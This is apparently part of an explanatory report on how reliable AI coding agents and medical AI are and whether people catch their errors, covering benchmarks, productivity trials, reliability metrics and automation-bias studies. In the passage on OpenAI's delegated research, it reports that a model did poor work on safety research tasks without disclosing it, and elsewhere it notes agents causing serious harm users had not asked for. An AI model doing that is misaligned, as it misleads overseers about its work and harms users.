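The blockers can be demanding. In one task, the agent has to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but if somebody later changed where warnings go, only the first line would go to the new place. The agent's change failed a blocker and scored zero. A human reviewer might have asked for a small correction and then merged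 it, so a FrontierCode score measures how often an agent's first attempt is ready to merge, but is much less informative about how much work remains when it isn't.

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores: 51.8% on all 150 tasks (the Extended set), 34.3% on the hardest 100 (Main) and 13.4% on the hardest 50 (Diamond). Because each set contains the next, the model must have scored roughly 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. How capable it looks therefore depends heavily on which set is quoted.

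By autumn, the best model scored 54.6% on the Main set of version 1.1. This version gives zero to any run in which the agent looked up a solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by a research group that tracks AI progress. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, introduced larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. It also compares eight models on both versions:

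| Model | Version 1.1, Main set | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

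Claude Opus 5.5's score fell between the two versions because the tasks got harder. The rise from 34.3% in June to 54.6% in the autumn reflects both better models and changed rules, so it is not a clean measure of progress. Comparisons within one version are safer. The eight models are within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 but spread over 28 points on version 2.0, where the tasks are larger and leave more unspecified.

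Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because SWE-2 is its own model. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model in September with its version 1.1 score, which was within a point of that of Anthropic's more expensive Claude Fable 5.1. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. Epoch AI republishes Cognition's figures without running the tests itself. It is somewhat reassuring that SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth on the new version.

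It is also unclear how well people would score on the benchmark. Lu and colleagues give no score for human programmers, and in 80% of the version 2.0 tasks the reference answer differs from the change the project merged. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written fixes they reviewed. A score of 45% is well short of the benchmark's ideal, but it may be closer to what an ordinary professional would score.

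### Security flaws

Tests are especially weak evidence that code is secure. Most tests check that a program does what its users want, while a security flaw usually lets someone do something they shouldn't be able to do. Suppose an agent writes a web page that shows customers their invoices. A test logs in as a customer, opens that customer's invoice and passes. It would also pass if the customer could see other people's invoices by changing a number in the web address. To catch that flaw, somebody has to think of the attack and test for it.

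The studies of mergeable code give little evidence of how often agents leave such security holes. The form METR's maintainers filled in had no separate category for security. FrontierCode 2.0 includes security patches, but its overall score combines them with every other kind of task.

Under some of Cognition's criteria, an agent told to fix a bug in one part of the code should infer that it must also fix the same bug in a similar part nearby. This matters for security because an attacker can exploit any copy of a vulnerability that the agent missed.

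Human code has security holes too. While checking the benchmark's tasks, one of Cognition's AI agents found a vulnerability in code that a project had already merged, and the company reported it to the maintainers. Agents can evidently find flaws that human reviewers missed, but this doesn't show whether the code agents write has more or fewer flaws than a person's. Passing tests or scoring well on a benchmark is therefore not a good reason to skip a security review.

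### Do agents save developers time?

An agent that writes code in minutes can still slow its user down, because the user has to explain the task, then read and correct the result. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

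Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Those tools are now long out of date, and the trial covered experts working in code they knew very well, so the 19% figure is not evidence about today's agents. The developers' mistaken impression still matters because many current claims about speed rely on users' own reports.

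METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). Among the new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR also considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

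Some developers refused to join the trial. Others joined but held back the tasks they most wanted to use AI for, and 30% to 50% of the developers told METR they had done this. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other six, and the developer submits only those six, the trial will show no effect from AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

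The time developers spent on a task had also become hard to measure, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some ran several agents at once. METR thinks that the trial probably understated the benefit and that AI was saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before, but it couldn't say how much.

METR's more recent *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examined how fast a whole company was improving its models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from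 AI, and that the estimated rate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even if the estimate is right, it can't make up for the failed trial, because a company's rate of progress depends on much more than how quickly its programmers finish a task.

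When OpenAI surveyed 101 of its own staff about how much they value agents, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Such respondents clearly find agents very useful, but the 2025 trial is a good reason not to convert their answers into hours saved. Experienced developers very probably work faster with current agents than without them, but the size of the gain is unknown.

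### Success depends on the task

The same OpenAI research, published on 18 November as *Research acceleration* (2026), covers the tasks that the company's researchers hand to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and in an estimated 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

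Agents did worse on longer tasks. In October, they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, seven months earlier, the figures were 23% and 13%.

Some of that increase may have come from changes in which tasks the researchers chose to delegate. A team that stops giving agents hopeless tasks will see its success rate rise even if the agents stay the same. OpenAI acknowledges this and says the figures don't isolate changes in capability. The failures also include tasks that an agent completed after a person stepped in, so not every failure was wasted work.

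The variation between kinds of work is probably real, because it also appears at Microsoft, where .NET maintainers accepted the agent's clean-up work far more often than its performance work. Cognition's experience with Devin suggests that this is partly because models have trouble working out what users intend, respecting unstated constraints and anticipating the long-term consequences of a change.

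In interviews, OpenAI's researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement and the amount of "AI slop", The Rundown AI reports. Each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, far more work than one person could review line by line. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done poor work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

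## How can reliability be measured beyond average accuracy?

Merge rates and benchmark scores are averages, but a supervisor also needs to know whether an agent would succeed again on the same task, whether rewording the task would make it fail, whether its confidence helps predict its errors, and how much damage those errors do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) drew on safety-critical fields such as aviation and nuclear power to split reliability into these four dimensions, and tried to measure each separately.

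### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it gets the same task several times. Robustness is whether its performance holds up when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, which Rabanser and colleagues define narrowly, covers how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score is better.

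| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 − the average difference between two runs' mix of actions (Jensen-Shannon divergence) |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − the average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another (edit distance) |
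| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation ÷ the mean, averaged over cost, time and so on |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with altered data formats and tools ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
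| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − the average gap between confidence and accuracy, across groups of answers with similar confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | The chance that a random success had higher confidence than a random failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
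| Safety | Harm | 1 − the average severity, across tasks in which it broke a rule |

Suppose an airline's AI agent should approve a certain refund and does so in three runs out of five. Its outcome consistency on that task is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. It would score 1 if it approved the refund every time, but also if it wrongly refused every time, because the metric is designed to measure consistency regardless of accuracy. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, succeeded on only 16.7% of tasks. Because it mostly failed the same tasks each time, its outcome consistency was 0.80, higher than that of ten of the other fourteen agents.

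With five runs per task, an agent whose results were coin flips would average 0.2 for outcome consistency, not 0, because five flips can't split evenly. Figures from the first version of the study are out of date because the original formula mistakenly gave zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed at all. The researchers corrected the formula after readers pointed out the mistake.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out, because an average can hide rare disasters. Their safety score has a similar weakness, though:

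safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a broken rule × average severity)

An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always at the maximum severity of 1, scores 0.99, while one that breaks a minor rule (severity 0.25) in 8% of tasks scores 0.98. Most supervisors would prefer the second agent, so they should look at compliance and harm separately.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks. Each model did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

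Accuracy climbed steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The newest models on the dashboard, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, were clearly more accurate than earlier models. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The dashboard has no results for the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, so it doesn't show whether the pattern still holds.

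Accuracy on the leaderboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this contrast comes from the way the scores work. Even the weakest agent coped perfectly with tool failures, which left no room for improvement on that metric. An agent that went from 0.69 to 0.87 would also close more than half of its gap to a perfect score, which isn't obviously "small".

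The individual metrics are more informative than the total. Recent models break rules much less often, although wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation on τ-bench. Most models recover well from technical faults. Rewording the instructions without changing the request still causes problems, especially on GAIA, where several models became much less accurate. Outcome consistency has improved little, and smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more.

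Reliability might not need its own measure if accuracy were high enough, since a system that is always right is also consistent. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this reasoning but say high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, which they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach. Extending the trend in a straight line would bring perfect reliability within three years. They don't believe that projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, though they present this as a guess.

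### Repeated success

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The same arithmetic applies to a job with eight steps that must all go right. People often use figures like this to argue that agents are too unreliable for long or repeated work.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Some tasks are easy for a given agent and some are beyond it, so its failures cluster. An example comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks succeed half the time, GPT-5's average is 50%. Two other agents with the same average could behave very differently:

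| Pattern | Average success | Tasks passed 8 times out of 8 | Tasks passed at least once in 8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds half the time | 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0 |
| A third always succeed, a third never do, a third succeed half the time | 50% | 33% | 67% | 0.67 |
| Half always succeed, half never do | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |

With the first agent, a supervisor can't leave any task unchecked, because the agent may fail today at a task it completed yesterday. But retrying is very effective if there is a dependable test of whether the result is right. Even without such a test, running the task twice and comparing the answers will expose many of the errors.

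Retrying the last agent wastes money, and agreement between two of its runs is no evidence that they are right. The supervisor's job is to find out which tasks the agent can do and give it only those, which then need much less checking.

GPT-5's pattern requires some of both, but it is difficult to tell the groups apart. If GPT-5 succeeds at a task once, there is a two-in-three chance that it always succeeds at that task. After three successes in a row the chance is 89%, and after five it is 97%. A team that tries an agent once on each kind of task and then relaxes its checks will therefore be wrong fairly often. These odds also assume that the next task is the same as the last, and Google's researchers have found that the pattern may not hold even for a nearly identical task.

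### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that need the same skill. The researchers ran every question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a family four times.

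The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right all 16 times, they averaged 86%. Small differences on one try also became large ones:

| Model | Right on one try | Right 16 times out of 16 | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column is the single-try figure raised to the 16th power. Both models did far better than that because their errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

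However, a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the near copies in the same family. Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any error, the model missed only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly on every run. This is a problem for supervisors, who will naturally assume that an agent that handles one task well can handle another just like it.

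The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores are not error rates for everyday use. The scores also don't show that people are more reliable. Volunteers working without calculators or other tools got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt, which is below the leading models, and nobody tested whether people would get all 16 right. The scoring also counts refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 percentage points, but a supervisor can see a refusal, whereas a wrong answer may look correct.

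Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped a lot with text and symbols but hardly at all with images. For Gemini 4 Carbon, switching from low to high effort added 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions and 3.1 on visual ones. Most of the images were AI-generated and none of the results test radiology, but they are a reason not to expect longer reasoning to fix a general-purpose model's mistakes on scans.

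### Calibration and discrimination

A supervisor who can't check every answer wants to know which ones are likely to be wrong. Whether the system's confidence scores help depends on their calibration and discrimination. In a well-calibrated system, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A system can have either property without the other.

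Take three systems that each answer ten questions and get seven right:

| System | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| B | 95% | 85% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| C | 95% | 30% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, because it gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. But its confidence is the same for every answer, so a supervisor would have to check all ten to find the three errors. (Its discrimination is 0.50, the same as guessing, if ties count as half.)

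System B is badly overconfident. Anyone who trusted its 85% confidence would probably let all three errors through. But its ranking is perfect, so a supervisor who had learned from past cases that 85% is a bad sign could find every error by checking three answers. System C is good at both calibration and ranking, and its Brier score, which combines the two, is by far the highest.

Systems A and B have nearly the same Brier score, although B is far more useful once somebody has studied its record. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, since an organisation can compare past confidence with past results and adjust the confidence scores. This doesn't help with system A, whose scores contain no information about which answers are wrong. Discrimination is therefore the measure to use when deciding which cases a person should see.

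Discrimination has also improved less than calibration. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models, especially Claude models, are much better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but stayed about the same or got worse on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the dashboard gets 80.0% of tasks right but has a discrimination score of 0.54, so its confidence is nearly useless for identifying the tasks it gets wrong. The tests of general-purpose models on difficult radiology cases showed a similar weakness.

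These results depend on how Rabanser and colleagues obtained the confidence figures. They asked each model to rate its own work from 0 to 100 after finishing. Using a second model as a judge or looking at the model's internal probabilities might work better, but they chose self-rating because it is the only method readily available to most users of commercial models.

### Time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the time a human expert typically needs for tasks that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon indicates how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

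METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports the 80% horizon, where the same curve crosses 80%.

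A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, can be much shorter at 80% than at 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Even on 25-minute tasks, the model would fail one time in five. Few employers would leave a professional's work unchecked at either success rate, so a supervisor would want a 99% horizon.

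METR doesn't publish a time horizon for 99% reliability. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives about half a minute, but measuring that directly would require a great many tasks that take people only seconds, and such tasks are hard to design and time. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If one task in a hundred were impossible, a perfect agent would appear only 99% reliable. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to grow at a similar rate to the published ones, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

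The curve is also uncertain for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the suite introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just 5 of those, and the rest were estimates. Once an agent can do nearly everything in the suite, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of long tasks and on the curve's assumed shape. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

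METR has since added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that in the November update, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), suggests that the trend is more robust than any single horizon. When it allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold improvement from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

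### How close the tests are to professional work

GAIA and τ-bench contain no mammograms and no large software projects. The researchers used only 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a very small sample, because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Calibration was noticeably better on the corrected set than on the full one, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The researchers also had to close several loopholes in GAIA, including one that let agents look up the answers online. They connected the models to their tools with only one software set-up per benchmark, so a commercial coding agent built on the same model might behave differently.

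METR's tasks are closer to a programmer's job, but they are self-contained, the instructions are clear, and a program can score the result. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who knows the code. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole, as the maintainers did in its study of merged code. It also found that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter.

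Work that calls for judgement is even harder to test. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two led its index of overall capability.

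The Princeton metrics are probably more useful than the Princeton scores, because a hospital or software company can calculate the metrics on its own cases, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend. Which metrics matter depends on the system. A coding agent may take a different route on every run, so repeated runs are essential. Conventional mammography software usually gives the same image the same score each time, so repeating the test would reveal nothing. It is vulnerable instead to changes in conditions, like the one in London that raised the false alarm rate, and a hospital can detect this problem only by testing the software on recent images from its own machines.

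## Do professionals catch the AI's mistakes?

Even if a hospital or software company carefully measures an AI system's reliability, the system will still make some errors that professionals need to catch. In experiments with medical images and coding agents, people have missed a large share of the AI's errors.

### Why checking is hard

A good system makes few errors, so a person who checks its work mostly confirms correct answers. In the earlier screening example, a radiologist who rechecked the cleared mammograms would read about 800 for every missed cancer. PRAIM's radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal. At that pace, the radiologist would have 16 seconds to notice the one cancer in more than three and a half hours of reading.

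Experiments rarely reproduce this monotony, because each reader would have to look at thousands of images. For example, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. Readers who see cancer in half the cases may stay more alert than they would in a screening clinic, so reader studies could overestimate how many errors people catch in practice.

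Reviewers are also short of time. AI saves labour only if checking its work takes less time than doing the work, so employers have a reason to keep checks quick. The problem is worst in coding, because agents write code much faster than people can read it.

It is also hard to judge an answer independently after seeing it, because people tend to anchor on the first answer they see and adjust too little from it. A radiologist may look for reasons to agree with an AI's mark on a scan, or search less thoroughly if there is no mark. Language models could make this worse, because they can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a plausible concern, but none of the studies it covers tested it directly.

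### What radiologists do when the AI is wrong

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

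A later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used brain scans. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. The table shows how often the readers in each experiment gave the right answer, which for these ten scans was that nothing was wrong:

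| Readers' experience | Mammograms, AI right | Mammograms, AI wrong | Brain scans, no AI | Same brain scans, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Wrong suggestions badly misled inexperienced readers in both experiments. Experienced readers were misled less in the mammography experiment and apparently not at all in the aneurysm experiment, but that experiment had only three readers in each group.

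The mammography figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so the drop includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The aneurysm experiment is a better test of the harm because it compares the same scans with and without AI. Using the same scans matters because AI may be wrong on images that people also find difficult. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections from 21 images, and a fictitious AI gave the wrong diagnosis for three of them. The participants did worse on those three even without the AI, but the gap widened once they saw its suggestions, so the wrong advice probably did some harm. Overall, their accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the AI, because it was usually right.

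These error rates can't be used to predict error rates in a clinic. Dratsch's imaginary product was wrong in 30% of the cases that counted toward the results, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Such frequent errors may have made some readers more cautious. If so, a more accurate product would make fewer errors, but each one would be more likely to mislead them. The readers also knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

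Some professionals make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They disregarded a correct AI suggestion and gave a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. They changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one after a correct suggestion in only 8.3% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

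Telling experts to trust themselves is therefore only a partial answer. It would also waste the help AI can give, which can be large even for experienced doctors. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, specialists in emergency medicine improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with AI support.

### One dangerous command

Coding agents can ask their users to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people answer these permission prompts. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.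 The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%). An Anthropic AI classifier that reviews each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the automated check could stop a command, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone would have blocked.

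The testers also did worse on the commands that the check missed. They caught only 5.2% of the 116 commands that it let through, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If human and machine errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, not 6. Presumably some commands looked harmless enough that both missed them. With the check actually running, people might read more carefully if they saw only the few doubtful commands, or less carefully if they trusted the check to stop anything serious.

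Anthropic sells Claude Code, the agent used in the experiment, and published the result to support making the automated check its default. The testers worked on an artificial project and had no code or data of their own to lose, so a developer with a real database at risk might well block more than 13.6%. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the experiment. Without that figure, the check's score is hard to judge, because a useless check that blocked everything would score 100%.

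Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Habit is the obvious explanation for the testers' drop. Another possibility is that testers who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so those who saw a dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start.

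In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. A stronger sign of weak oversight is that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison doesn't rely on the artificial project, but it is weaker in other ways because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm.

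When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single actions. A plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best, whereas judging a single command may require technical details that the user has forgotten or never knew. Plans also come up less often than permission prompts, and rejecting one wastes little work because the agent hasn't carried it out yet.

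The contrast suggests that developers' attention is more useful for a few decisions about what the agent should do than for every step it takes. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

### Do people keep the skill to check?

Even an attentive reviewer needs enough skill to recognise an error. People may lose that skill, or never acquire it, if AI does most of the work. The best-known evidence that people lose skill this way comes from a study of colonoscopy.

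Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the live video, and from then on they switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

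The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the drop, doctors who had used it for only a few months were missing growths they would have found before.

However, other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

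The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% before the software was introduced. This supports the suspicion, because a change in patients or workload would have lowered the rate on both kinds of day. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a drop on days without AI, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any loss was probably in less dangerous growths.

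A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. Mori also worked on the Polish study. This time the measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

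| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After both groups stopped using it, neither group's performance differed significantly from before AI. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before AI (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The adjusted figure in the Polish study was 0.69, so the Norwegian data are consistent with a modest loss but not one that large, although the two measures differ. The result for inexperienced doctors is less reassuring because they should have improved with practice, which could hide a loss, and because three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

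Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and a few months seems unlikely to have erased much of what they knew. If AI did cause the drop, they probably became less watchful because they were used to its help. That would still matter on any day when the software failed or missed something.

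### Learning to code with AI

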